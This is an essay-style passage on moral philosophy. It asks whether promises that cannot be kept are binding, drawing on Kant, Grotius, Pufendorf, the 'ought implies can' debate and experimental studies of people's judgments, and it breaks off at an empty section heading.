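# Whether a commitment that cannot be kept is binding, and how misrepresenting a commitment differs from breaking it

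## Promises and the ways they can be impossible to keep

A promise is a commitment by which one person, the promisor, takes on an obligation to another, the promisee, to do something. Most people who make a promise are able to keep it, but some are not. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for centuries over whether a promise binds someone who cannot keep it, and over what is wrong with making a promise that cannot be kept.

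The best-known case is the second of Immanuel Kant's four examples of how to apply the categorical imperative, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A man needs to borrow money. He knows that he will not be able to repay it, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a fixed date. He has enough conscience left to ask whether making this promise is permissible. Kant answers that it is not, because if everyone in need made promises they knew they could not keep, nobody would believe such promises.

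The borrower's promise raises two questions: whether it binds him, so that he now owes the lender a repayment he cannot make, and what he did wrong by making it. Kant addresses only the second. He asks whether it is right to make the promise, and does not discuss what the man owes once he has the money. The two questions are separate, though easy to confuse because the man looks bad either way. Someone who mistakenly believes he can repay does not lie when he promises to, but the lender may still have a claim on him. And if an impossible promise is not binding, the borrower never breaches an obligation to repay, and anything he did wrong was in taking the loan on that promise.

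### What sets a promise apart

Suppose a borrower wants to reassure a lender. He could make a prediction, such as "I'll probably have paid you back by June." If he has not paid by then, he was mistaken, perhaps carelessly. He could instead state an intention, such as "I'm planning to pay you back by June." The Dutch jurist Grotius, in *On Promises* (1625), held that a person who says this sincerely is not to blame merely for changing his mind later, since people have a right to do so. Or he could say "I promise to pay you back by June", which the lender could hold him to. For the Scottish philosopher Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises* (1740), the difference is that a promisor expresses a resolution and also accepts that nobody need trust him again if he fails. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, describes a man who says that he promises to come to a friend's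 show, then adds that he may change his plans if he gets a better offer. The man does not seem to have promised, even though he used the word.

A vow such as "I vow to God that I'll pay off my debts" can sound much like a promise. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas took vows to be promises to God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes a different view, held by some recent philosophers, that vows are resolutions that allow no exceptions and are not made to anyone. On either view, the vow is not made to the lender, so the lender cannot release the speaker from it.

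Public pledges are harder to classify. When a company announces "We will repay every customer by June", it may be promising each customer, or it may only be solemnly stating an intention. The weaker reading fits what the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf (1673), in *On the Duties of Contracting Parties in General*, described as an "imperfect" promise, in which the speaker is serious and asks the hearer to believe him but gives the hearer no right to demand performance. He thought that powerful people who promise their support usually mean it this way, because they want gratitude for a favour. Such a speaker has a duty of truthfulness more than of justice. Whether a pledge creates an obligation to anyone therefore depends on whether its maker gave anyone the right to demand performance, which the pledge may leave quite unclear.

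An ordinary promise creates an unusual kind of obligation. Nobody has to promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, but those who do must perform. They owe performance to the promisee in particular, whereas everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. The promisee can also cancel the obligation, as when a lender tells a borrower to forget about a debt. But the promisee may refuse to do this, or may have died. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered promises whose effects have changed completely by the time they fall due. He thought most people would agree that the promisee ought then to release the promisor, but he found it hard to decide what the promisor owes if the promisee refuses.

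The obligation is also pro tanto, meaning that it is real but can be outweighed. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens (2016) imagines having to choose between a lunch promised to a friend and a child waiting at school for a lift home. Going to the child may be perfectly justified, but Owens thinks that the promise still binds, the friend is wronged, and it makes sense to ask for the friend's forgiveness.

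He recognises an obligation by three marks. It makes sense for a person to do the thing simply because of the obligation, it makes sense to leave certain attractions of doing otherwise out of the decision, and guilt and blame are normally apt if the person fails. These marks are useful for analysing impossible promises because one can ask which of them still apply when the promise cannot be kept.

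### Why promises bind

Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from. Its source may affect whether the borrower's inability to keep the promise can remove the obligation.

One answer appeals to the expectations that promises invite. On this view, as the American philosopher Scanlon (1998) describes it in *Promising*, breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. His own version is Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full. Roughly, if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do X, knowing that B wants to be assured of it, and all this is in the open between them, then A must do X unless B consents otherwise or A has a special justification. Warning B in time is not enough, although it is under Scanlon's other principles about expectations, according to the lecture notes in Pomona College's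 *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023). None of the conditions requires that A be able to do X. Kant's borrower therefore seems to meet them if the lender believes him, and his inability can help him only as a "special justification". The account has more trouble when the promisee doesn't expect the promise to be kept. Scanlon's example is the Profligate Pal, who has broken so many promises that the friend lending him money does not expect it back. Scanlon thinks Pal must repay out of gratitude. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, finds this unconvincing, since the lender can make it clear that he is offering a loan and not a gift, in which case Pal owes the money because he promised it.

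A second answer appeals to the social practice of promising. Hume argued that no act of the mind could create an obligation by itself, and that people invented promises because they needed them. His example is two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests. A form of words that puts the speaker's reputation at stake solves the problem. The twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls added a moral argument from fairness, that a person who takes the benefits of a just practice must follow its rules, and a promise-breaker is free-riding. On Hume's view, a secret intention not to perform does not free the promisor, since a practice with that exception would be of little use. One could also ask whether people are better served by a practice that excuses those who cannot perform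 or by one that holds them to their word. Scanlon objects to practice theories because a broken promise seems to wrong the promisee first of all, not the practice or everybody who relies on it.

The third answer is that promising is a power to give someone else authority over one's own conduct. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz justified this power on the grounds that it helps people shape their lives and cooperate. Owens, in earlier work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks that people often want the authority for its own sake. If a friend promises me a lift home, I gain the right to require it of him, and I may care about that right apart from wanting to know how I will get home. Shiffrin grounds the power in close relationships, because people must be able to bind themselves to one another to conduct those relationships on terms of equal respect. None of these accounts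 requires the promisee to believe that the promisor will perform, so the Profligate Pal case poses no difficulty for them. Liberman objects to Owens that promises to people who then die do pose a difficulty, because nobody remains to hold the authority. Impossible promises also seem to be a problem, because if promising means handing over control of something I do, it is unclear what I hand over when the act was never in my control. Grotius had already concluded that a promise takes its force from the promisor's right to make it and cannot extend beyond that right.

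### Kinds of unkeepable commitment

A commitment is unkeepable when the person who made it (the promisor) cannot perform it. Performance may have been impossible when the promise was made (initial impossibility) or may have become impossible later (supervening impossibility). The obstacle may prevent everyone from performing or only the promisor, and the promisor may or may not have caused it. In any of these cases, the promisor may or may not have known when promising that performance was or would become impossible.

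| Kind | Example | The promisor knew | The promisor did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible for anyone | Promising to deliver a painting that burned last night | The seller watched the fire | The seller is abroad and has heard nothing |
| Impossible for this person | Promising to repay a loan without the means to do so | The borrower has done the sums, as in Kant's case | The borrower is counting on wages from a firm that has already collapsed |
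| Impossible jointly with another promise | Promising one's only £1,000 to each of two lenders | The borrower remembers the first promise | The borrower has forgotten it |
| Impossible only later | Losing the repayment money when a bank fails | The borrower had heard that the bank was about to fail | The failure surprises everyone |
| Made impossible by the promisor | Gambling the repayment money away | The borrower already planned to gamble it | The borrower gives in to temptation months afterwards |

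These kinds of impossibility overlap. The gambler's promise became impossible only after he made it, and he caused that himself. The person who promises the same £1,000 twice also caused his own difficulty.

Pufendorf treated the first two kinds alike, since he held that nobody can bind himself to what is impossible *for him*, even if others could do it. But what is impossible for a person can change as his means change. Grotius allowed for this by holding that if the thing is not in the promisor's power now but may be later, the obligation is suspended until it is. That would cover many insolvent borrowers, who might find work or inherit, but not Kant's man, who knows that he can never repay.

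Conflicting promises differ from other impossible promises because the promisor can keep either one, but not both. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that the earlier promise makes the later one void, and Pufendorf agreed, arguing that the promisor has already given the right away. Owens disagrees. In his example, he promises to have lunch with one friend and later promises John to help him move house at the same time. John cannot move without help, so perhaps Owens ought to keep the later promise. Yet the lunch still has the features of an obligation. Likewise, someone who knowingly borrows more than he can repay should feel guilty towards whichever lender he leaves unpaid. If Owens is right, being unable to keep both promises does not free a person from either.

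Pufendorf held that when a promise later becomes impossible to perform, what the promisor owes depends largely on fault. If chance was the cause, the agreement could be void, though the promisor would have to return anything already received from the other side. A promisor who had weakened his own powers "by guile or serious fault" had to make every effort to perform and might also be punished. The view that inability excuses is least attractive in such cases of culpable inability.

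A seller who promises a painting that has already burned cannot deliver it, whether or not he knows about the fire. But his knowledge determines whether he has deceived the buyer or innocently misled him. A seller who could easily have telephoned to check falls between these cases. Grotius holds that a promisor who relies on a false supposition because he neglected to check it must repair the damage, and that he owes this because of the injury he caused, not because of the promise.

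### Cannot, will not and should not

People use "I can't" loosely. A borrower who says "I can't repay you" may have no money, which makes his promise impossible to keep. But he may also say it when he has the money and prefers to keep it, or needs it for his daughter's operation, and in both of those cases he could still repay.

*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) offers a workable test for "can" by limiting obligation to what a person has both the ability and the opportunity to do. If a flood cuts a debtor with plenty of money in his account off from every bank, he has the ability to repay but not the opportunity, so he is as unable to repay today as someone with no money.

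Unwillingness to keep a promise can look like inability from the outside. The Profligate Pal never repays his loans, and one might wonder whether he can. In Shiffrin's retelling, the lender tells him to shape up, which makes sense only if the fault is in his character and he could do better.

Older writers blur the line between what a person cannot do and what a person should not do. Pufendorf divided impossible conditions into the physically and the morally impossible, and argued that a law against an act takes away a person's power to bind himself to do it. On this view, a promise to rob a bank would fail for much the same reason as a promise to fly. Owens thinks the comparison is a mistake, and his best evidence is a case in which someone promises a scarce drug to one group of patients and then discovers that it would save more lives elsewhere. Perhaps she should break the promise. But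 she would much prefer that nature made it impossible to keep, because then she would only grieve for the first group, whereas if she sends the drug elsewhere she wrongs them and has reason to seek their forgiveness. Owens concludes that moral necessity can justify breaking a promise but does not dissolve the obligation or lift the guilt as physical incapacity does. The argument depends on sharing his reaction to the case, so it will be less convincing to someone who feels only regret on the patients' behalf.

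Kant's passage on the borrower moves between "cannot" and "will not". The borrower's maxim is to promise repayment "although I know that I never can do so", but when Kant imagines everyone acting on it, he describes people who promise "with the purpose of not keeping" their promises. Both kinds of promise may be equally dishonest, but they raise different questions about what is owed. There is room to doubt that a borrower who can never repay owes the money, while a borrower who is able to repay but intends not to gives no such reason for doubt.

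## The argument that inability cancels the obligation

Roman law had a maxim, *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. This seems to imply that Kant's borrower cannot owe the lender repayment, because he cannot repay. The full argument is as follows.

1. A promise binds only if it obliges the promisor to perform.
2. A person is obliged to do only what that person can do.
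3. This promisor cannot perform.
4. So this promise does not bind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the borrower's promise binds him must reject at least one of them. Philosophers argue mostly about the second, which they call "ought implies can", but the first and third also need some care.

### What the promisor has to be unable to do

Even if a promise to repay does not oblige the borrower to repay, it might oblige him to do something else, such as warn the lender. The first premise would then be false, and the argument could show only that his promise does not bind him *to repay*. This narrower conclusion still matters, since repayment is what he promised.

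Whether the third premise is true depends on exactly what the person promised. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, imagines someone who has offered to treat friends to a birthday dinner and finds, when he asks for the bill, that he has left his wallet at home. He can no longer keep a promise to pay the bill himself, but if a friend offers to cover it, he can still keep a promise that the restaurant will be paid.

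The argument also depends on what "can" means. On Vranas's test, a person can do something if they have both the ability and the opportunity. They need not be likely to succeed, so a weak chess player who has a game arranged with a stronger one can win. But they must know how to do it. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe cannot open it without force, even though they can dial any ten digits, including the right ten. By the same reasoning, a borrower whose only hope is the lottery cannot repay, although he can buy any ticket in the shop.

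Temptation, however strong, does not count as inability on this test. Vranas points out that nicotine addicts refrain from smoking on aeroplanes and that kleptomaniacs generally avoid stealing in front of a police officer, so they can control themselves, even if they find it extremely hard. Other readings of "can" are more lenient. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, take it to mean that the act is feasible, and Bassford, in *Ought Implies Can or Could Have*, describes feasibility in terms of what people can bring themselves to do. If inability of that kind cancelled obligations, Scanlon's Profligate Pal, who never manages to pay anyone back, might owe nothing merely because he is weak-willed, which is a good reason to prefer a stricter test.

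### Why think that "ought" implies "can"?

In some cases the principle seems too obvious to need defending. Bassford imagines that a burglar has tied Ray to a chair. A friend sees him through the window and tells him that he ought to call the police, and Ray answers that he can't because he is tied up. The friend seems to have no good reply. Perhaps because the principle can seem so obvious, there are surprisingly few direct arguments for it, as Bradley (2024) remarks, and its defenders spend most of their effort answering objections.

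Vranas offers a direct argument in three steps. If people have an obligation to do something, they have a reason to do it. If they have a reason to do it, it is one of their potential actions. If it is one of their potential actions, they can do it. The last step is true by definition, because he defines potential actions as things the person can do. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the middle step, which amounts to the claim that nobody has a reason to do what they cannot do. Someone who thinks that the borrower ought to repay is unlikely to accept that claim. Vranas admits that the step may be more controversial than the principle he uses it to prove.

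He defends it by describing what would follow without it. Suppose that people had a reason to do whatever it would be good for them to do. Then a mother whose baby lies in the path of a train would have a reason to run faster than light, and the target of a nuclear missile would have a reason to make it vanish by waving at it. These results are absurd, but they count only against that very permissive theory of reasons. One could hold that promises give people reasons to do the impossible without holding that every good outcome does, but one would then have to say that a mother who had *promised* to run faster than light would have a reason to do so.

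Howard-Snyder (2006), in *"Cannot" Implies "Not Ought"*, argues instead that the principle explains facts that would otherwise be puzzling. For example, people who cannot do the best thing often ought to do something else, such as getting help or doing the promised thing later. If Ray still ought to ring the police while he is tied up, it is unclear why he should shout for the neighbours instead. The principle also explains why a stronger obligation overrides a weaker one when a person cannot fulfil both, and it accounts for "necessary enablers", the steps a person has to take to do something else. A dinner guest normally ought to set off for the dinner, but not if a flood has closed the road and she could never arrive. Opponents can offer rival explanations, such as that Ray should shout because that is the closest he can come to doing what he ought.

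Bradley also discusses an argument based on the intuition that inability is an excuse. This seems to me the weakest of the arguments, because people normally offer excuses for not doing something they should have done.

Someone who had no obligation has nothing to excuse. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) raises a related difficulty with an example in which Brit promises to meet Dan for a beer but has a car accident on the way. Most people would stop saying that she ought to meet him, but this may be because the accident was not her fault rather than because she cannot get there. Testing which explanation is right requires a case in which the promisor is to blame for being unable to keep the promise.

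### Making oneself unable

The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave such a case in 1984. Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to the cinema, which is 65 minutes from the meeting place, so from then on he cannot arrive on time. If "ought" strictly implies "can", it is not true from five onward that Adams ought to meet Brown at six, and he seems to have escaped his obligation by going to the cinema. The philosopher Michael Stocker, whom Vranas quotes, makes the same complaint about debts. He says it would be a bad joke for a man who has squandered his money to suggest that he no longer ought to repay what he owes.

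Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that "ought" only conversationally suggests "can". Someone who says a room is cold may be suggesting that somebody close the window, though the words do not mean that. Similarly, people who tell others what they ought to do are usually giving advice, and because advising the impossible is pointless, they suggest that the others can do it. The suggestion disappears when the speaker has some other purpose, such as blame. Brown does not contradict himself if he complains that Adams ought to meet him at six and adds that Adams can no longer get there. On this view, Ray's answer to his friend shows that the advice was useless, but not that it was false.

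King argues in *‘Ought Implies Can’* that this reading fails, and that so does R. M. Hare's view that "ought" presupposes "can". Vranas replies by looking more closely at what people say. In his example, a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine boards a plane to Seattle at 8.30. If he rings her at 8.57, she may well protest that he ought to be there by nine. But she could say the same at 9.01, when he is clearly no longer obliged to be there by nine. And if he asked her at 8.57 what he should do, she would tell him to come back as soon as he can. Vranas concludes that her protest expresses blame, or a view of how things should have been. Sinnott-Armstrong also separates blame from advice and could accept most of this, so ordinary speech does not obviously favour either of them.

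Some objections don't depend on people causing their own inability. *Counterexamples to ought implies can* describes King's example of parents who tell their child to apologise to Grandma. A real apology expresses certain feelings, and the child may be unable to summon them. Promises can also require feelings, as when someone promises to love another person for life. Vranas would say that people in such cases ought to behave accordingly and cultivate the feeling over time, which they can usually do.

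The philosopher Peter Graham raises another objection, based on the use of force. Suppose a man with an irresistible compulsion is about to attack a stranger. Bystanders may forcibly stop him, which suggests that the attack would be wrong even though he cannot refrain from it. A defender of the principle can answer that the stranger's right to safety justifies the force, whether or not the attacker has an obligation to refrain. Vranas compares a person in this state to a malfunctioning robot, to which obligation does not apply. Graham's argument is also hard to apply to promises, because a promisor who cannot perform is usually not doing anything a bystander could stop.

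### The reply from timing

Defenders of "ought implies can" have a better answer to the case of Adams, which is that obligations and abilities both change over time. At noon, Adams is both obligated and able to meet Brown at six. Michael Zimmerman calls such an obligation remote because a person has it before the time to act on it. Adams violates it when he goes to the cinema and makes the meeting impossible. By six he no longer has the obligation, but he has already done wrong. Cohen, in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, similarly distinguishes between what people ought to do before and after they become unable. Adams ought to meet Brown until five, but after that it is only true that he ought to have kept himself free to do so.

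This has to be reconciled with the fact that people would blame Adams for missing the meeting, not just for going to the cinema. Vranas addresses the same problem in the wedding case by arguing that when the man boards the plane, he violates an obligation he still has to avoid doing anything that would make him miss the ceremony. People then blame him for the bad consequences of boarding, which include his absence from the wedding. Some critics object that he is to blame for boarding only because he is to blame for not turning up. But if the woman cancels the wedding just after he boards, he is still to blame for boarding, even though he is no longer to blame for failing to turn up.

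Both sides agree that an obligation to do something by nine no longer exists at 9.01. They disagree about whether it ends at the deadline or as soon as the person becomes unable to fulfil it. Vranas argues for the earlier time, using the example of someone who has promised to return a rare book to a friend by nine but has lost it in a distant country. At 8.30 he gets the chance to buy the only other copy, which would please her almost as much. He clearly ought to buy it and give it to her. Vranas thinks it just as clear that he is not obliged to give her both copies, and infers that the obligation to return the first has already lapsed. An opponent need not accept this, because one natural explanation of why he must give her the second copy as a substitute is that he still owes her the first.

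The reply from timing means that people can sometimes get rid of obligations they dislike. Vranas observes that everyone has to accept this to some extent, because a student who owes a professor an essay could end the obligation by killing the professor. But neither the student nor Adams escapes blame, and neither does Paul, a wealthy father in Vranas's later paper. Paul promises his daughter an apartment in Manhattan if she ever gets a doctorate, but he has gambled his fortune away by the time she gets it. He then has no obligation to buy her the apartment, but he had an obligation not to make buying it impossible, and he violated that obligation by gambling. If thieves had taken the money, the obligation to buy the apartment would have lapsed without his violating any obligation.

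### When there was never a time of ability

The reply from timing does not help with Kant's borrower, who could not repay when he made the promise and never can. He was never both obliged and able to repay, so he never violated an obligation by making repayment impossible. The reply explains what Adams did wrong by pointing to his trip to the cinema, and the borrower did nothing equivalent. If "ought implies can" is true, anything the borrower did wrong was in making the promise, and he did not commit a breach.

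Vranas gives a purer example. Paula, who is very poor, promises her son that she will give him a French château next month if she first wins a thousand dollars in the lottery. A thousand dollars would not even cover the down payment. Vranas thinks that she has no obligation to buy the château, not even a conditional one to buy it if she wins. The case would be different if the prize were large enough to pay for the château.

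Versions of the principle differ on cases that fall between those of Adams and Paula. On Vranas's version, a person has an obligation only while they can fulfill it. Bassford's version, "ought implies can or could have", also allows an obligation that the person can no longer fulfill but could have when they first took it on. Howard-Snyder requires only that at some time the person can do the thing by the date in question. Taken literally, that time could be before the promise.

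| Does the principle leave room for an obligation to perform? | Vranas: able now | Bassford: able now or at the start | Howard-Snyder: able at some time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, already at the cinema, promised to meet Brown | No | Yes | Yes |
| A seller promised a painting that had burned the night before | No | No | Yes |
| Paula promised a château she could never afford | No | No | No |

The last column gives a strange result for the painting, because whether the seller owes it to the buyer should not depend on whether he could have delivered it last week, before he had promised anything. Bassford's version avoids this result and matches the common feeling that Adams is still obligated and Paula never was.

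However, Bassford's and Howard-Snyder's principles concern what people ought to do all things considered, whereas promises create pro tanto obligations. Paula could have a pro tanto obligation to buy the château under both principles, as long as buying it is never what she ought to do all things considered. Showing that her promise does not bind her to buy it at all requires a principle about pro tanto obligations, such as Vranas's.

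But it is hard to say what Paula's pro tanto obligation would amount to. Usually such an obligation gives way because something else outweighs it, and the person could have fulfilled it by choosing differently, but nothing outweighs Paula's promise. Two of Owens's three marks of obligation are also missing. She knows that she cannot buy the château, so it would make no sense for her to try to buy it because she promised, and she has no decision to make in which she could set aside the attractions of doing otherwise. She might feel guilty, but perhaps only about having raised her son's hopes.

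The marks fit better when the promisor does not know that he cannot keep the promise. A seller who has not heard about the fire may sensibly load his van and turn down a higher offer because he has promised the painting to someone else. But his actions reflect what he has good reason to believe he owes, whereas Vranas's principle is about objective obligations, which depend on the facts whether or not the person knows them.

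### Two promises for the same evening

Three claims that many people would accept cannot all be true: that promises create obligations to perform, that "ought" implies "can", and that people sometimes make promises they cannot keep. The philosopher Julia Driver has raised this problem, particularly for people who make incompatible promises. Politicians often make such promises, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because they lose track of their many commitments. People who make incompatible promises will inevitably break at least one, which raises the question of whether they are under any obligation at all.

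Driver denies that "ought" strictly implies "can", but accepts a practical limit on what anyone can call on a person to do. On her view, even a promise to do the impossible commits the person who makes it, and politicians who promise too much are still obliged to do as they promised. Vranas lists her with Sinnott-Armstrong among those who treat the link between "ought" and "can" as conversational.

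Incompatible promises may not need so drastic a solution. Suppose that on Monday Anna promises to have dinner with Ben at seven on Friday. On Tuesday she promises Carla that she will come to her concert across town, also at seven on Friday. On Wednesday Anna is able to have dinner with Ben, and she is able to go to the concert, but she is not able to do both. If one applies "ought implies can" to each promise separately, both obligations survive. A contradiction appears only with a further assumption, the agglomeration principle, that someone who is obliged to do one thing and obliged to do another is obliged to do both:

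1. Anna is obliged to go to the dinner, and she is obliged to go to the concert.
2. So she is obliged to go to the dinner and the concert (by agglomeration).
3. So she can go to the dinner and the concert (by "ought implies can").
4. But she cannot.

Driver would block the step from 2 to 3, but there is a good reason to block the step from 1 to 2 instead. Ben has a claim to Anna's company at dinner and Carla has a claim to her presence at the concert, but neither has a claim to both, so it is unclear to whom Anna would owe the combination. *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas 2024) describes a similar case involving several people's promises. If each runner in a race has promised to finish first, and each is able to, it does not follow that anyone can bring it about that they all finish first.

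If Anna had instead promised Ben that she would be at the dinner and the concert at the same time, she would have made a single promise to do something impossible, and rejecting agglomeration would not explain how it could bind her. So only someone who thinks that promises like this one, or Paula's, oblige the promisor to perform needs Driver's solution. Conflicting promises do not require it if each could be kept on its own.

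This leaves room for Owens's view that both of Anna's promises bind her. Hobbes, who thought that the earlier promise cancels the later one, assumed that people ought to do whatever they are obliged to do, and it cannot be true that Anna ought both to go to the dinner and to miss it. Owens rejects the assumption, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that someone can have an obligation to do a thing, and another person a right to ask for it, even though on reflection it ought not to be done. If Carla would otherwise be playing to an empty hall, perhaps Anna ought to go to the concert. Owens thinks she would still owe Ben more than an explanation and a dinner on some other night, because it would still make sense for her to go to his dinner simply because she had promised.

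Some philosophers, including Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, think that obligations conflict in this way only when the person is at fault, as Anna is for saying yes to Carla. Owens disagrees, and promises can conflict through bad luck. Anna might have promised Ben dinner on the day he leaves hospital and promised Carla to attend her first concert, whenever it takes place. Both could then fall on the same Friday. She would not have been careless in making either promise, and it would be arbitrary to declare one of them void.

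The reply from timing applies once Anna has taken her seat at the concert and can no longer reach Ben by seven. On Vranas's view, her obligation to have dinner with him ends at that point, and she has violated it by going to the concert, even if she was right to go.

### Giving away a decision one does not have

A second argument that unkeepable promises are not binding does not depend on "ought implies can". Suppose that to promise is to give someone else the authority to decide whether one does something, and that nobody can give away authority they do not have. Paula has no decision to make about whether to buy a château, because she will not buy one whatever she decides. She therefore has no authority to give her son, and her promise does not bind her to buy one.

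This argument would hold even if Sinnott-Armstrong and Stocker were right about obligation. It also distinguishes Paula's case from Adams's without relying on when obligations expire. At noon Adams could decide whether to meet Brown at six, and he gave that decision away, so what he did at five could not take it back.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "a decision one does not have", which can mean two things. Someone may lack the right to decide, or may have the right but be unable to carry out the decision. A man who cannot swim is still entitled to decide whether to swim the Channel. Paula is likewise entitled to decide whether to buy a château, so if promising transfers that right, she can transfer it. The argument works only if promising transfers effective control over what will happen.

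Most accounts of promising are not committed to that. On Scanlon's account, the promisor creates an assurance and does not transfer anything. On a practice account, as Owens explains, whether awkward promises bind depends on the costs and benefits of different rules, which nobody can work out from the idea of obligation alone. A practice that held people to impossible promises might be harsh but would not be incoherent.

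The argument fits most naturally with what Owens calls the natural right theory, on which people can promise because they already have a right to control their own conduct. Grotius compared promising to giving away property, and thought that a promisor gives away part of his liberty. Taken literally, this comparison implies that people cannot give away what they lack. But a liberty is a right, and Paula has the liberty to buy a château even though she is unable to. Grotius excludes promises like hers by adding that the thing promised must be, or be able to come, within the promisor's power. He uses "power" to cover both what is lawful and what is possible, which makes the two limits look more alike than they are.

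More recent natural right theorists have loosened the rule. On Owens's reading, Shiffrin and the philosopher Gary Watson deny that a promise to do something inherently immoral is valid, but accept that conflicting promises sometimes are. On a strict transfer theory, Anna had already given her Friday evening to Ben and had nothing left to give Carla. If her promise to Carla can still bind her, people can sometimes give authority over a decision that is no longer theirs. The natural right theorist then needs a further reason to say that Paula cannot.

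Owens's own account is also about authority, but he doubts that anything literally passes from one person to the other. He thinks a promise's power to give the promisee authority depends on whether people have an interest in having that authority. So he is not committed to the argument, though he might reach the same conclusion if nobody has an interest in being able to demand the impossible.

One test is to ask what difference release would make. Owens applies it to a promise to drive the getaway car in a bank robbery. If the robbers release the driver before the raid, he avoids committing a further wrong, which suggests that the promise had bound him. If Kant's lender forgives the loan before it is due, he also seems to release the borrower from something, and lenders sometimes forgive debts they have no hope of recovering. But the borrower has had the lender's money, and may owe it back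 for that reason even if his promise was void. Paula has received nothing from her son. If he tells her that she need not buy him the château, he may spare her some embarrassment, but it is hard to see what obligation he has lifted.

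## What people judge when someone cannot keep a promise

Philosophers on both sides of the debate about "ought implies can" appeal to what people ordinarily say. Ray's reply from his chair seems to support the principle, and Stocker's debtor who has squandered his money seems to count against it. Since about 2015, several groups of researchers have tried to find out what people think by giving participants a short story about someone who cannot do what he promised, or what his job or ordinary decency requires, and asking whether he still has an obligation to do it.

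### Obligated but unable

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments with US residents recruited online. In the first, Walter promises to pick Brown up from the airport, but on the day he has a serious car accident and cannot go. Participants chose the best of four statements about whether Walter was obligated to pick Brown up and whether he was able to. Although everyone accepted that Walter was "literally unable" to go, 80% chose the statement that he was obligated but unable. Participants did not blame him, however, and their agreement that he deserved blame averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 7.

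In another version, Walter cannot go because he has clinical depression. 88% said that he was obligated but unable, and the average blame rating rose to 4.49. But only 32% accepted that he was literally unable to go, so this version is a weaker test of what people think about inability.

| Story | Participants | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Walter cannot keep his promise because of an accident or depression | 80 | Obligated but unable: 80% (accident), 88% (depression) |
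| 2. A playground safety worker sees broken glass, but sudden paralysis or a panic attack stops him picking it up | 160 | "Ought" or "has a duty" but unable: 88–98% across versions |
| 3. The airport promise again, with half the participants imagining themselves as the promisor | 164 | Obligated but unable: 89% (themselves), 76% (Walter) |
| 4. A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers | 41 | Has a duty to rescue both but unable: 93% |
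| 5. A man with paralysed legs sees a girl drowning | 81 | Ought to save her but unable: 88% (sudden paralysis), 95% (paralysed since birth) |
| 6. A man cannot swim fast enough to save the girl | 81 | Ought to save her but unable: 90% (he can't), 95% (no human could) |
| 7. The man at the pond either can swim to the girl or is suddenly paralysed | 160 | When paralysed: 78% said morally obligated but unable, 74% said neither legally obligated nor able |
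| 8. Walter's accident again, with half the participants choosing between statements about blame | 79 | Obligated but unable: 85%. Not blameworthy and unable: 97% |

In the first three experiments, the person could have acted until something went wrong, so participants may have been thinking of the obligation he had before then. The fifth is harder to explain this way, because a man whose legs have been paralysed since birth was never able to rescue the girl. Buckwalter and Turri also worried that people had avoided the alternative answer because saying he "ought not" to save her sounds odd, so they asked 80 new participants whether he had a "duty" to save her. 85% still said that the man with lifelong paralysis did.

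The seventh experiment checked whether participants were simply calling everything an obligation. Most denied that the paralysed man had a legal obligation to save the girl. But 61% also denied it when he could swim to her, so their answers are weak evidence about whether inability cancels legal obligations.

Based on the last experiment, Buckwalter and Turri tentatively suggested that ordinary morality accepts "blame implies can" instead of "ought implies can". Cohen finds it hard to state this principle in a way that makes it true. For example, a lifeguard may be to blame now for not saving a child who drowned an hour ago, even though she can no longer save the child. Walter's accident is also a weak test, because he did nothing wrong and people might excuse him for that reason alone.

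### When the promisor is at fault

Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, compared someone who is to blame for being unable to keep a promise with someone who isn't. They adapted a case from Sinnott-Armstrong, who was one of the researchers. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version he leaves on time but his car breaks down. In the other he decides he doesn't want to have lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11.45. Participants read both versions and rated, from −50 to 50, how far they agreed that at 11.45 it was "still true" that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Henne and colleagues report that 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, but 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose.

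Adams is equally unable to arrive in both versions, so Chituc and colleagues think the difference comes from blame. To test this, they had 195 participants read that Adams had promised to meet his employer on a train and that his car had broken down on the way to the station. Participants rated whether he ought to keep the promise, whether he could, and whether he was to blame. Those who blamed him more tended to say more strongly that he ought to keep it, but across participants, "ought" ratings were not significantly related to "can" ratings.

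In a third experiment, described in Buckwalter's *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, Brown promises to meet Adams at the cinema. Participants tended to agree that Brown ought to be there on time if he had deliberately waited until it was too late, and to disagree if his car had broken down. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) reanalysed the answers of participants who had said that Brown could not get there. These participants' "ought" ratings correlated with their "can" ratings (r = 0.32, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one), unlike in the train story, and also with blame (r = 0.40). But neither the correlation with "can" ratings nor its absence in the train story is good evidence about the principle. Once the analysis leaves out people who thought the promisor could keep his promise, the "can" ratings differ only in how emphatically people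 said that he couldn't. The difference between the two versions of the lunch story is better evidence, because there the researchers changed whose fault it was.

### What participants thought the question was

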